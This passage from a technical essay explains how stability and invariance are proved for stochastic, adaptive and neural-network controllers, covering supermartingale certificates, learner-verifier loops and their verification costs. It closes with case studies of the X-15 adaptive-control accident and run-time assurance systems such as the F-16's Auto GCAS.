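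With constant noise, only the finite-time row applies, and the bound depends heavily on the choice of V. Suppose the system starts at zero and must stay within |x| ≤ 5. With V = x², the probability of leaving this range within N steps is at most N/25, a bound that is useless after 25 steps. The steeper function V = exp(x²/3) is about 4,160 at |x| = 5 and rises by at most 0.95 per step on average. This gives a probability of at most 23 per cent of leaving within 1,000 steps, compared with a true figure of about 1.5 per cent.

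*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses the third row to prove stability. Its functions come from proofs that programs making random choices will finish. Unlike the classical stochastic Lyapunov condition, this one also bounds the time to settle. But it assumes that no disturbance can take the state out of the target region, so that region must already be robustly invariant. In the example with zero-mean noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the region is |x| ≤ 1. Outside it, V = |x| falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, so a state starting at 100 takes at most 200 steps on average to reach the region. That bound is loose, since without noise the state gets there in seven steps.

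The last row comes from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022). To guarantee success with probability p, V must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), it must fall by at least ε on average. Because V is nonnegative, it can't keep falling for ever, so the state eventually reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). The gambler's bound limits the chance of reaching such a high value to 1 − p. For a success probability of 90 per cent, V must be at least ten times as large on the unsafe states as at the start, and for 99.9999 per cent, at least a million times as large.

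Žikelić and colleagues used neural networks for both V and the controller. They verified success probabilities of at least 93.3 per cent for a linear system with limited inputs, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for steering around two obstacles. The controllers may do better, but a guarantee that allows one failure in ten is far too weak for an aircraft or a car. The guarantee also covers only the time until the state reaches the target, so it doesn't rule out a crash afterwards.

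Researchers have since extended supermartingales to every requirement that linear temporal logic can express. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) covered requirements that hold with probability 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to lower probabilities.

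Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues attach an automaton to the system to track progress on the requirement, and then use one function for safety and another for liveness. The safety function starts at or below a negative number η and is at least zero wherever the requirement has already failed for good. While it is negative, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and its possible changes in any one step must lie within a range of width M. The probability of never reaching a failed state is then at least

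1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

The liveness function must fall on average except when the automaton registers progress, so progress keeps recurring unless the state leaves the safe region.

The running example is a random walk whose position x starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1, and the walk gets stuck if x passes 100. The requirement is "always eventually x ≤ 0". Using x − 100 as the safety function gives η = −97, ε = 0.5 and M = 3, so the probability of getting stuck is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

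The exponential makes this bound far stronger than the gambler's, but the bound only holds if the safety function keeps falling forever. This can happen in a walk that drifts ever further from danger, but not in a machine that noise moves around a fixed operating point within a bounded region, because a continuous function has a lowest value there.

### The adaptive controllers that failed

An engineer can treat model error as a disturbance only if the error has a size limit, but the error often grows with the state. Suppose the true system is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) plus an effect that the model omits. If the omitted effect never exceeds 0.4|x(k)|, the state shrinks by at least 10% at every step. If the effect can reach 0.6|x(k)|, the state may grow by 10% per step. An exponentially stable loop therefore tolerates errors proportional to the state, up to a margin that depends on the controller's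 gains.

An *adaptive controller* changes its own gains while it runs. A simple one regulates

x' = θx + u + d,

where θ is an unknown constant and d a disturbance. It applies u = −kx and raises the gain by the rule k' = x². Without a disturbance, the function x²/2 + (k − θ − 1)²/2 has derivative −x², so x converges to zero whatever θ is. By the late 1970s, control theorists had proofs of this kind for a wide range of adaptive controllers.

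With a constant disturbance, however, x never quite reaches zero, so the gain k keeps rising, roughly as the cube root of time. Anyone watching x would see it keep shrinking while k grows without limit. In the model this does no harm, because no gain is too high.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed what happens when the model omits something. The stability proofs at the time all assumed that the designer knew exactly how many times the output must be differentiated before the input appears. Nobody knows this number exactly for a real machine, because real machines have fast dynamics, such as motor lags and vibrations, that no model fully includes. The proofs also left out disturbances.

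The test machine looked like a first-order system that responds in about a second, but it also had two well-damped modes about 15 times faster. Under the first-order model, the feedback loop is stable at any positive gain. With the fast modes included, it becomes unstable when the gain exceeds about 17. In one simulation, the command was constant and a small ripple disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle, but the gain kept drifting, and after several hundred seconds the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure, because the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. Commands that oscillated at the wrong frequency destabilised the system much sooner.

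Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Some control theorists put part of the blame on the test commands. A constant command provides too little information to determine two gains, so the gains can drift along a line of equally good pairs. But an engineer who installs such a controller can't always choose the commands, let alone the disturbances. The stability proofs were correct, but no real machine belonged to the class of models they covered.

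*Robust adaptive control*, which developed in response, limits the drift in several ways:

- A *dead zone* stops the adaptation when the error is small. In *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019), the error then converges to the dead zone instead of to zero.
- *Projection* keeps the gains within fixed bounds. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that all signals then stay bounded for a certain class of omitted dynamics, and demonstrates this on Rohrs's example.
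- A *leak*, known as σ-modification, constantly pulls the gains back towards zero.

Each of these provides practical stability instead of exact convergence. With a leak, the simple controller's rule becomes k' = x² − σk. If θ is positive and there is no disturbance, x settles at √(σθ) instead of zero. With σ = 0.01, that is 0.1 if θ is 1 and 1 if θ is 100. The engineer doesn't know θ, so can't predict the remaining error. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of the method. It is a serious weakness in a safety argument, because a neighbourhood of unknown size can't be compared with a constraint set.

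It took much longer to work out how much unmodeled dynamics a given controller can tolerate. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* dates the foundations of the theory to the early 1980s but describes practically useful stability margins as a long-standing open problem.

### Error bounds for learned models

When a controller relies on a learned model, a proof needs a bound on the model's error. Suppose the controller has cancelled everything the model predicts, leaving x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + r(x(k)), where r is the model's error. If |r(x)| ≤ 0.5 whenever |x| ≤ 1, the interval [−1, 1] is invariant. The bound only has to hold inside the interval, where the engineer is most likely to have data.

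An engineer can bound r by assuming that it changes by at most L per unit of x. If the engineer has measured r exactly at points 0.1 apart, then between those points it exceeds the nearest measured value by at most 0.05L. However, the engineer can't establish L from the data alone, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near recorded data and large far from it. Theorists use these standard deviations to derive bounds such as "with 95 per cent probability, the error is at most b standard deviations at every state at once". Schoellig and colleagues list what a designer can build on such bounds, including control that satisfies constraints with a stated probability and robustly invariant sets computed for the worst case within the bound.

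This 95 per cent applies once, to an error bound that is either right or wrong from the start, whereas noise gives the machine a new chance to fail at every step. If the bound is right and there is no other noise, the interval stays invariant for ever. If it is wrong, the proof guarantees nothing for any car in a fleet that uses the same model. The bound has to hold at every state at once, because one that holds with 95 per cent probability at each state separately could easily fail somewhere along a trajectory of 1,000 steps.

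The probability is also conditional on the assumptions behind the Gaussian process. The designer must choose a *kernel*, which specifies how similar the function's values at nearby states should be, and the standard theory assumes independent Gaussian measurement noise. If the kernel is suited to smooth functions, the model's error bounds may be too narrow for a joint that sticks and then slips. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression is similarly overconfident if the designer has chosen the wrong basis functions. Unless the designer allows for wear, all of these bounds describe the machine as it was when the data were recorded.

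*Conformal prediction* avoids assumptions about the function and the shape of the noise. The engineer sets aside some recorded cases, computes the model's error on each and uses one of the largest errors as the bound. With 99 cases, the 95th smallest error bounds the error on a new case with a probability of at least 95 per cent. To cover a whole trajectory, the engineer has to treat each complete run as one case and score it by its largest error. The bound then covers a new run only up to the same length, so it supports invariance only over a finite time. A bound that fails at most once in a million runs requires at least 999,999 recorded runs.

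The remaining assumption is that the new run is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Feedback makes this hard to satisfy, because if the engineer uses the bound to design a safer controller, that controller will steer the machine through different states from those in the recordings. The 95 per cent then no longer applies, and the engineer has to record new runs with that controller or bound how much the change can increase the errors.

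## Proving the properties for neural-network controllers

Once engineers have a model and a bound on its error, they can prove stability or invariance by checking the sign of an expression such as V' at every state. If the controller is a neural network, that expression contains all the network's weights, so nobody can check its sign by hand. Researchers therefore use one program to propose a certificate and another to try to refute it. The transformer that guesses Lyapunov functions from equations also relies on a separate checker, but for neural-network controllers the certificate is usually a second neural network, which the proposing program often trains together with the controller.

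### The learner and the verifier

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, built a loop that many later methods share:

1. The learner starts with a controller designed for the linear approximation near the equilibrium, and with a network V whose weights are random.
2. It samples states and adjusts both by gradient descent, aiming for V > 0 and V' < 0 at every sample.
3. The verifier searches the whole domain, not just the samples, for a state where V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0.
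4. If it finds such a state, called a *counterexample*, the learner adds it to the samples and goes back to step 2. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the loop ends.

The learner's loss, which Chang and colleagues call the *Lyapunov risk*, is

average over the samples of [max(0, −V) + max(0, V')] + V(0)².

The following car example shows how the loop works. To keep it short, the controller stays fixed and the learner adjusts only the coefficients of a quadratic V.

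| Round | Candidate V | V' | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e² + v² | 1.68ev − 0.32v² | (1, 1), where V' = 1.36 |
| 2 | e² + 6.25v² | −2v² | (1, 0), where V' = 0 |
| 3 | e² + ev + 6.25v² | −0.16e² − 0.16ev − v² | none |

In round 1 the learner might have sampled the states (1, −1), (−2, 1), (0, 2) and (3, −1). V' is negative at all four, so the loss is zero, even though V' is positive in 44 per cent of directions from the equilibrium.

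More samples make such a large oversight unlikely, but they cannot rule out small ones. In eight dimensions, a box a tenth as wide as the domain in every direction fills only a hundred-millionth of its volume. A violation can even be a single point. Consider

x' = −x(x − 1)(x − 1.8),

and let V be the function that is zero at x = 0 and has slope x(x − 1)(x − 1.8). V is positive everywhere else, and V' = −(x')², which is never positive. The Lyapunov risk is therefore exactly zero, whichever states the learner samples. But V' is also zero at x = 1 and x = 1.8, and every state above 1 converges to 1.8 instead of 0. Learners often require V' to be below a small negative number for this reason, which turns each bad point into a short interval that a sample can hit.

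During training, some methods replace the verifier with a search that takes less computation but misses some violations. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for systems whose parameters vary, uses gradient ascent to look for states that break the condition. Its first stage ends when fewer than 1 per cent of the states in this search break it. This is a sensible point to stop training, but it does not prove that the condition holds for the other states.

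### Two families of verifier

An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Chang and colleagues use a solver called dReal to search the domain, except for a tiny ball around the equilibrium, for a state that violates the conditions they want to prove, meaning one where V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0. If dReal finds no such state, there is certainly none. If it reports one, this may be a false alarm, because dReal allows a small numerical error when it reports a violation. A false alarm does no harm, since the learner uses the state as another sample.

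This method needs smooth networks because V' involves the slope of V. In discrete time, the condition compares two values of V instead of using its slope, so piecewise-linear networks are allowed and mixed-integer programming can do the search. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) verified their networks this way in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They also used a neural network as the controller, whereas Chang and colleagues' controllers were almost always linear.

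The second family computes guaranteed bounds. *Bound propagation* passes a box of states through the network layer by layer and returns a range certain to contain every output. If the range is too wide to show whether the property holds, *branch-and-bound* splits the box and repeats the computation on each piece.

The car's last candidate gives a small example. To prove that V' = −0.16e² − 0.16ev − v² is negative for e between 1 and 2 and v between −1 and 0, we can start by bounding each term separately. The first is at most −0.16, the second at most 0.32 and the third at most 0, so V' is at most 0.16, which is not enough to show that it is negative. We therefore split the box at v = −0.5. In the lower half the bound is −0.16 + 0.32 − 0.25 = −0.09, so V' is negative there. In the upper half the bound is exactly 0, so we split that half again at e = 1.5. The bounds on the two resulting pieces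 are −0.04 and −0.2, so V' is negative on the whole box.

With tighter bounds, a verifier can split the state space into fewer boxes. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train networks whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. This restriction loses little in principle, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small positive constant gives another Lyapunov function. The limit on the slope also yields limits on the second and third derivatives. The verifier can then evaluate the function and its slope at the centre of a box and bound only the effect of curvature. Halving the width of the box cuts the error in this bound to a quarter, but only halves the error in a bound based on the fixed rate alone.

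Suppose the system has n state variables. In the worst case, making the tolerance 100 times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by 100ⁿ with the simpler bound and by 100^(n/2) with the better one. For two variables these factors are 10,000 and 100. For eight they are 10¹⁶ and 10⁸, so better bounds slow the exponential growth but don't remove it.

### The hole around the equilibrium

Chang and colleagues' search leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, as do most methods of this kind, partly for numerical reasons. For the car's second Lyapunov function from the earlier analysis, V' can be as close to zero as −0.0128 times the squared distance from the equilibrium. At a distance of 0.01, its magnitude can be as small as about one millionth, and a verifier accurate to a thousandth couldn't confirm a decrease anywhere closer than 0.28.

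Small training errors are another reason to leave states near the equilibrium out of the check. Suppose x' = −x and the learner returns V = (x − 0.01)², whose minimum is at 0.01 instead of 0. Then V' = −2x(x − 0.01), which is positive between 0 and 0.01. The system is stable, but this V cannot prove it. If the verifier ignores states within 0.01 of the origin, V' is negative at every state it checks.

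If the decrease holds throughout a level set except in a ball inside it, the level set is invariant, and every trajectory in it eventually enters the smallest level set that contains the ball and stays there. This is called practical stability, or region stability in the terms of temporal logic. It doesn't imply that the state converges to the equilibrium, or even that the equilibrium is stable. Excluding the ball doesn't weaken the invariance claim, which depends only on the decrease at the boundary of the level set, far from the ball.

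The condition that the ball lies inside the level set is essential. Take the unstable system x' = x on the domain from −1 to 1, and exclude |x| < 0.1. Let V be 2 − x² outside the excluded interval and dip smoothly to zero inside it. V is positive and V' = −2x² is negative at every state the verifier checks, yet V falls because the state is moving away from zero, and every trajectory except the one at rest leaves the domain. Only the level-set condition reveals the flaw, because no level set both contains the excluded interval and fits inside the domain. Wei and colleagues check this condition separately.

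In *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran earlier methods on many versions of two standard problems. They show a candidate that passed verification but was not a Lyapunov function at all. Other candidates violated the Lyapunov condition near the equilibrium and passed only because the violations fell inside the ball excluded from verification.

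Their method also checks the region near the equilibrium, but it evaluates V' only on a dense grid, with points 0.002 apart for the pendulum. Without a bound on how fast V' changes between points, this thorough test is not a proof. They also say that an added term makes V positive by construction. As printed, that term depends only on the sum of the state variables' deviations from equilibrium, so it is also zero when the deviations are (1, −1) and does not guarantee that V is positive there.

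A quadratic term can close the hole properly. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use

V = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is the network. Near the equilibrium, the network's part of V is approximately a quadratic xᵀNx. They choose P = αP₁ − N, where P₁ gives the Lyapunov function of the linear approximation and α is large enough to keep P positive definite. The two parts then add up to αxᵀP₁x, whatever the network has learned. For the car, this would be a multiple of 4.125e² + 6.25ev + 22.66v².

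V' is then −α times the squared distance from the equilibrium, plus terms that shrink faster as that distance decreases. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos bound those terms to calculate a radius within which V' is certainly negative, and dReal checks everything outside it. Together, these steps prove true asymptotic stability. They demonstrated the method on two systems, each with two state variables and no controller to train. Su and colleagues handle the region near the equilibrium similarly for systems with noise, using a quadratic function and a solver that checks how far from the equilibrium the function remains valid.

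### How large a system, and how long it takes

Wei and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal and with α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation tool that Yang and colleagues had applied to learned Lyapunov functions in 2024. The tests ran on one desktop computer with one graphics card. The networks were small. V had 128 hidden units, and the controllers for the two largest systems had 32. The table gives the time to check that V decreases. For the larger systems, this check took far longer than the others.

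| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 16 minutes, or over an hour in half the trials | 4.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 3.8 seconds | numerical failure | 1.9 seconds |
| Third-order test system | 3 | about 2 minutes in one trial, over an hour in three | numerical failure | 1.3 seconds |
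| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | over 4 hours | numerical failure | 13 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 hours | numerical failure | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | over 12 hours | internal error | 9.5 hours |

The arm, with eight state variables, is the largest system for which any of the three tools completed this check. The check took 38 times as long with six variables as with four, and 68 times as long with eight as with six. If each additional pair of variables also multiplied the time by 68, ten variables would take about a month, and twelve, the number for a drone that flies freely in three dimensions, would take about five years. This extrapolation is crude because the systems differ in more than size, but Wei and colleagues also describe scaling as a fundamental open problem.

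Meng and Liu note that researchers have trained certificates for potentially much larger systems but generally have not formally verified them. A claim that a neural certificate "works" on a high-dimensional robot may therefore be based only on samples.

The arm's guarantee is also narrower than the word "stable" suggests. It covers joint angles within about 30 degrees of the target and a disturbance of at most 0.025 newtons, the weight of about 2.5 grams. The excluded ball has a radius of 0.24, nearly half the range allowed for each joint position. Some excluded region is unavoidable because a persistent disturbance prevents exact convergence. In simulation the arm settled much closer, to within 0.05 after about 5.5 seconds on average, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

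As printed, the algorithm also accepts a candidate once its upper and lower bounds are within a tolerance of one millionth of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly on the wrong side. For the arm, the required rate of decrease is a millionth of the distance from equilibrium. At distances below 1, this is smaller than the tolerance, so accepting a candidate on that ground would not strictly prove that V falls, whereas dReal's tolerance can only cause false alarms.

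The size of the verified region matters as much as the time. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) credits Chang and colleagues with regions up to 600 per cent larger than the guarantee for a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller. Wei and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to them. It gives the share of the test domain that each method could prove invariant:

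| System | LQR | Chang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 23% | 29% | 72% |
| Vehicle following a path | 51% | 44% | 62% |
| Third-order test system | 0.1% | 2.6% | 40% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.2% | training did not converge | 5.4% |

Part of the decline down the last column is due to geometry. An ellipse that touches all four sides of a rectangle fills 79 per cent of it, but the equivalent ellipsoid fills 52 per cent of a box in three dimensions, 31 per cent in four and 1.6 per cent in eight. A region that fills a small share of a high-dimensional box can therefore still extend most of the way to every face.

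Training can also fail before there is anything to verify. Lu and colleagues tried 150 versions of the pendulum problem and 90 of the path-following one, varying lengths, masses, speeds and random seeds. Without an extra loss term to enlarge the region, Chang and colleagues' method succeeded on 55 per cent of the pendulum problems and none of the path-following ones. Dai and colleagues' method succeeded on 69 and 29 per cent, but took over four hours per pendulum problem on average, compared with under two and a half minutes for Chang and colleagues'. Lu and colleagues' own method succeeded on 90 and 56 per cent, judged by the weaker standard of the grid. When a run fails, the engineer can't tell whether the loop is unstable or training failed by chance.

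*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller, learned from recorded data, that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a set height. The system has three state variables, and dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the chosen domain. In a numerical check, V also decreased well outside the certified level set, so the real region of attraction is probably larger than that set.

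### Staying stable while learning

All these methods verify a controller after training. A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware also needs to be safe during training, when its policy is still poor.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested such a method in 2017 on their simulated pendulum, whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The learner began with a model that understated the mass and ignored friction, and the controller designed from it was stable only in a small region. A Gaussian process learned the model's errors, and the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

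Each round had four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce the long-run cost, with a penalty where V might fail to fall.
2. Find the largest level set in which V falls at every grid point, even under the worst model error considered plausible, and by enough of a margin to cover the states between grid points.
3. Among the states and actions in that set, pick the one whose outcome is most uncertain, provided that even the worst plausible outcome stays inside the set.
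4. Try it, record the result and update the model.

The candidate Lyapunov function V was the policy's estimated cost-to-go, which is the estimated total cost of following the policy from a given state onwards. If each step has a positive cost, the remaining cost should fall at every step, so reinforcement learning often produces a candidate Lyapunov function as a by-product. The method still checks this candidate separately.

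After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true region of attraction. The policy performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell.

The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than the one proved for the method, in which the error bound holds at all states at once with high probability. Such bounds are very conservative and slow the learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced them with a fixed width of two standard deviations. The decrease then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states at once. The grid also limits the method to a few state variables. The check doesn't have to run in real time, though, because the old policy remains safe while the computer works on the next one.

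According to Kushwaha and Biron, the field has since moved from model-based to model-free methods, and combinations of Lyapunov and barrier functions have become the most active area since 2022. They sort the methods by where the certificate enters the training, for example as part of the reward, as a loss term, as a constraint, in a safety filter or as something to verify. These uses of the certificate are not equally strong. A reward or loss term makes a decrease in V more likely but guarantees no more than the Lyapunov risk does. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether a learned certificate remains valid when the network only approximates it and the system visits states unlike those in training.

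### Controllers that are stable by construction

One can avoid verifying each trained network by choosing a form of controller that is stable whatever its weights are. For the following car, let

own acceleration = p(e)·e + d(e, v)·v,

where p and d are neural networks with smooth outputs that never fall below 0.01. The energy of this loop is

V = (the integral of p(s)·s from 0 to e) + v²/2,

and its derivative is V' = −d(e, v)·v². By LaSalle's principle, every trajectory converges to the correct gap. Training can change the weights in any way it likes without leaving this class, so every policy it tries is globally asymptotically stable. There is nothing to sample or verify, and no hole around the equilibrium.

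Some of these controllers are unsafe. The original rule, with p = d = 0.16, is one of them, and it hits the leader when it starts 15 metres behind at the same speed. But if p is fixed at 0.16 and only d is trained, the energy V is 0.08e² + 0.5v² for every possible d, and it never rises. The collision-free level set V < 2 is therefore invariant under all of these networks, even if the learner changes the weights during a drive. The quadcopter that switched between stabilising gains had no such shared energy function.

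This construction relies on the car having simple equations and delivering any acceleration the controller commands. Lu and colleagues build their controller similarly for a wider class of systems. One part cancels the effect of the system's own motion on V, and another pushes V down. V cannot rise as long as the first part stays within the machine's limits. Where it exceeds them, they rely on training and checking.

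A designer can also build in only some of the conditions. Wei and colleagues point to networks g that never shrink or stretch distances by more than fixed factors. If g(0) = 0, half the squared length of g(x) is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so positivity needs no check. This would have saved little time for their arm, where checking positivity took nine seconds and checking the decrease took nine and a half hours.

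### Learned Lyapunov functions and learned barriers

The decrease condition is harder to check than a barrier condition because a proof of convergence must show that the state can't come to rest anywhere except at the equilibrium. A single other resting point, such as x = 1.8 in the earlier example, breaks the proof. Invariance allows such points, so in continuous time the verifier only has to check Nagumo's condition on the boundary. Wei and colleagues use this check to prove that their level sets are invariant.

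The margin is also larger on the boundary. For the car's level set V ≤ 2, the second Lyapunov function falls at a rate of at least 0.24 there, so a rough bound is enough to prove that it decreases. Near the equilibrium the rate shrinks to zero, so a verifier has to use ever smaller boxes.

The boundary has one dimension fewer than the set, but verifying a barrier for a machine with many state variables still takes a great deal of computing. If a verifier divides each axis of a square domain into 100 parts, about 4 per cent of the 10,000 cells lie on the edge. In eight dimensions, the same division gives 10^16 cells, and about 15 per cent of them lie on the boundary.

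For a learned barrier, the verifier must also check the barrier's sign on the starting states and the unsafe states. If the barrier is for a safety filter, the verifier must check the CBF condition throughout the set, not just on its boundary. When the action enters the equations linearly and each input has its own limits, the verifier only has to test the most favourable action at each state.

In discrete time, the state can jump across the boundary in one step, so the verifier must check every state from which one step could lead outside the set, not just the boundary. If the machine moves only a little in each control step, these states form a thin band near the boundary. If one step can cross the whole set, the verifier must check all of it.

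## What the guarantees cover in aircraft, cars, power grids and language models

Tools that verify neural networks have so far coped with about eight state variables, and an aircraft or a power grid has many more. Engineers who put learned or self-adjusting controllers into such systems therefore usually prove a property of some simpler part of the loop, or they rely on measurements. The two kinds of requirement look like this in four fields:

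| System | Stability requirement | Invariance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Pitch, roll and yaw rates settle at the commanded values | The aircraft stays clear of the ground and within its structural limits |
| Line of cars | Speeds settle, and a disturbance shrinks from one car to the next | No two cars touch |
| Power grid | The frequency settles after a power station fails | The frequency never falls to the level at which relays cut customers off |
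| Language model | None that researchers agree on | The text, or the agent's situation, never enters a set of failures |

### A controller that tuned itself to the edge of instability

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect near the top of its highest flights, at 108 kilometres, but their effect grew rapidly as it descended. Because a gain that suited one altitude was wrong at another, one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which set its own gains.

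NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 controller adjusted its own gain. The controller moved the tail in proportion to the difference between the aircraft's rate of pitch or roll and the rate the pilot had commanded, and the gain set that proportion. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This required no accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics, and it mostly worked well over 65 flights. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA rated the X-15-3, which used the MH-96, above the two X-15s with conventional controllers.

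The designers had no stability proof, because most of the theory of stable adaptive control came later. In flight, the gain often drifted to either side of the critical value beyond which the loop is unstable, but pilots usually didn't notice.

The trouble came from the tail surfaces, which could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. Oscillating 5 degrees either way once a second requires a peak rate of 31 degrees per second. A surface that can't keep up lags behind its command, and the lag reduces the control loop's damping, so a loop that is stable for small motions can be unstable for large ones.

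Large, slow signals also saturated the electronics in the part of the MH-96 that adjusted the gain. This hid the faster oscillation that the part was supposed to detect, so it raised the gain further. The oscillation then grew until the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate, and after that it sustained itself. Engineers call this a limit cycle, and the van der Pol car settles on one too. Because the same two tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one axis removed control in the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

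On 15 November 1967 it happened again, and Major Michael Adams was killed. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin, and came out of it into an inverted dive at 10:34:30. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

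The controller was one cause among several. Barshi and colleagues say the arcing motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude, triggered the accident. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the first malfunctions showed. They also think the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. But they attribute the break-up to loads from the limit cycle. The 1971 report gives a slightly different account, in which the saturated controls failed to damp the motions left over from the spin, and those motions overloaded the structure.

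On either account, the failure of stability led to a failure of invariance because nothing independent of the MH-96 protected the structural limits. The controller had an automatic limit on vertical acceleration, but it worked through the same tail surfaces, which had no capacity left. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

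In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) argue that an adaptive controller with a stability proof would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with its MH-96 controller and modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control. Given the same fault, an adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

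That claim goes further than the simulation can support. The 80 per cent loss is a guess at the effect of the arcing, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, so it never reached the situation in which the real one broke up. The proof allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, set at 30 degrees either way in the simulation. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, a later paper on the same design, also describes it as accommodating limits on magnitude. But NASA's explanation of the accident depends on a limit on how fast the surfaces can move. The proof may therefore be correct and still have left out the feature of the aircraft that mattered, as with the controllers that Rohrs and colleagues tested.

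In a 2015 NASA article, Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, says he thinks designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle. The reviewers explained it with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century. The technique replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with limited speed, with a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation, and then finds the size at which the loop sustains the oscillation. The adaptive part of the controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket has a more limited role than the MH-96. A fixed-gain controller provides most of the control, and the adaptive part raises the total gain when tracking errors are large and lowers it when it detects unwanted frequencies.

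### A simple controller that takes over

Run-time assurance uses a separate component to keep a system within its limits. In its oldest form, the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor checks an unverified controller and hands control to a simple, verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe set. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, which adjust an action as little as possible, Simplex switches controllers entirely. As with those filters, the proof doesn't depend on the main controller, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes may even be a person.

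The best-tested example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against a human failure. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

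Auto GCAS enforces an invariance requirement. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a terrain map plus a buffer. If the two meet, the computer flies the manoeuvre. The safe set is every state from which the manoeuvre still works, though nobody writes it down as a formula.

A rough formula is possible if the ground is flat, the wings are already level and the speed v stays constant. A 5 g pull-up from a dive at angle γ then loses a height of

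(v²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. The height above ground minus this loss is the aircraft's equivalent of the car's braking-distance barrier. At 400 knots and 45 degrees the loss is about 305 metres, and in a vertical dive it is about 960.

The designers also had to avoid interrupting pilots who were in full control. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various angles and recovered when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before the manoeuvre would scrape the ground. In the 45-degree dive, it should therefore wait until the aircraft is about 520 metres up.

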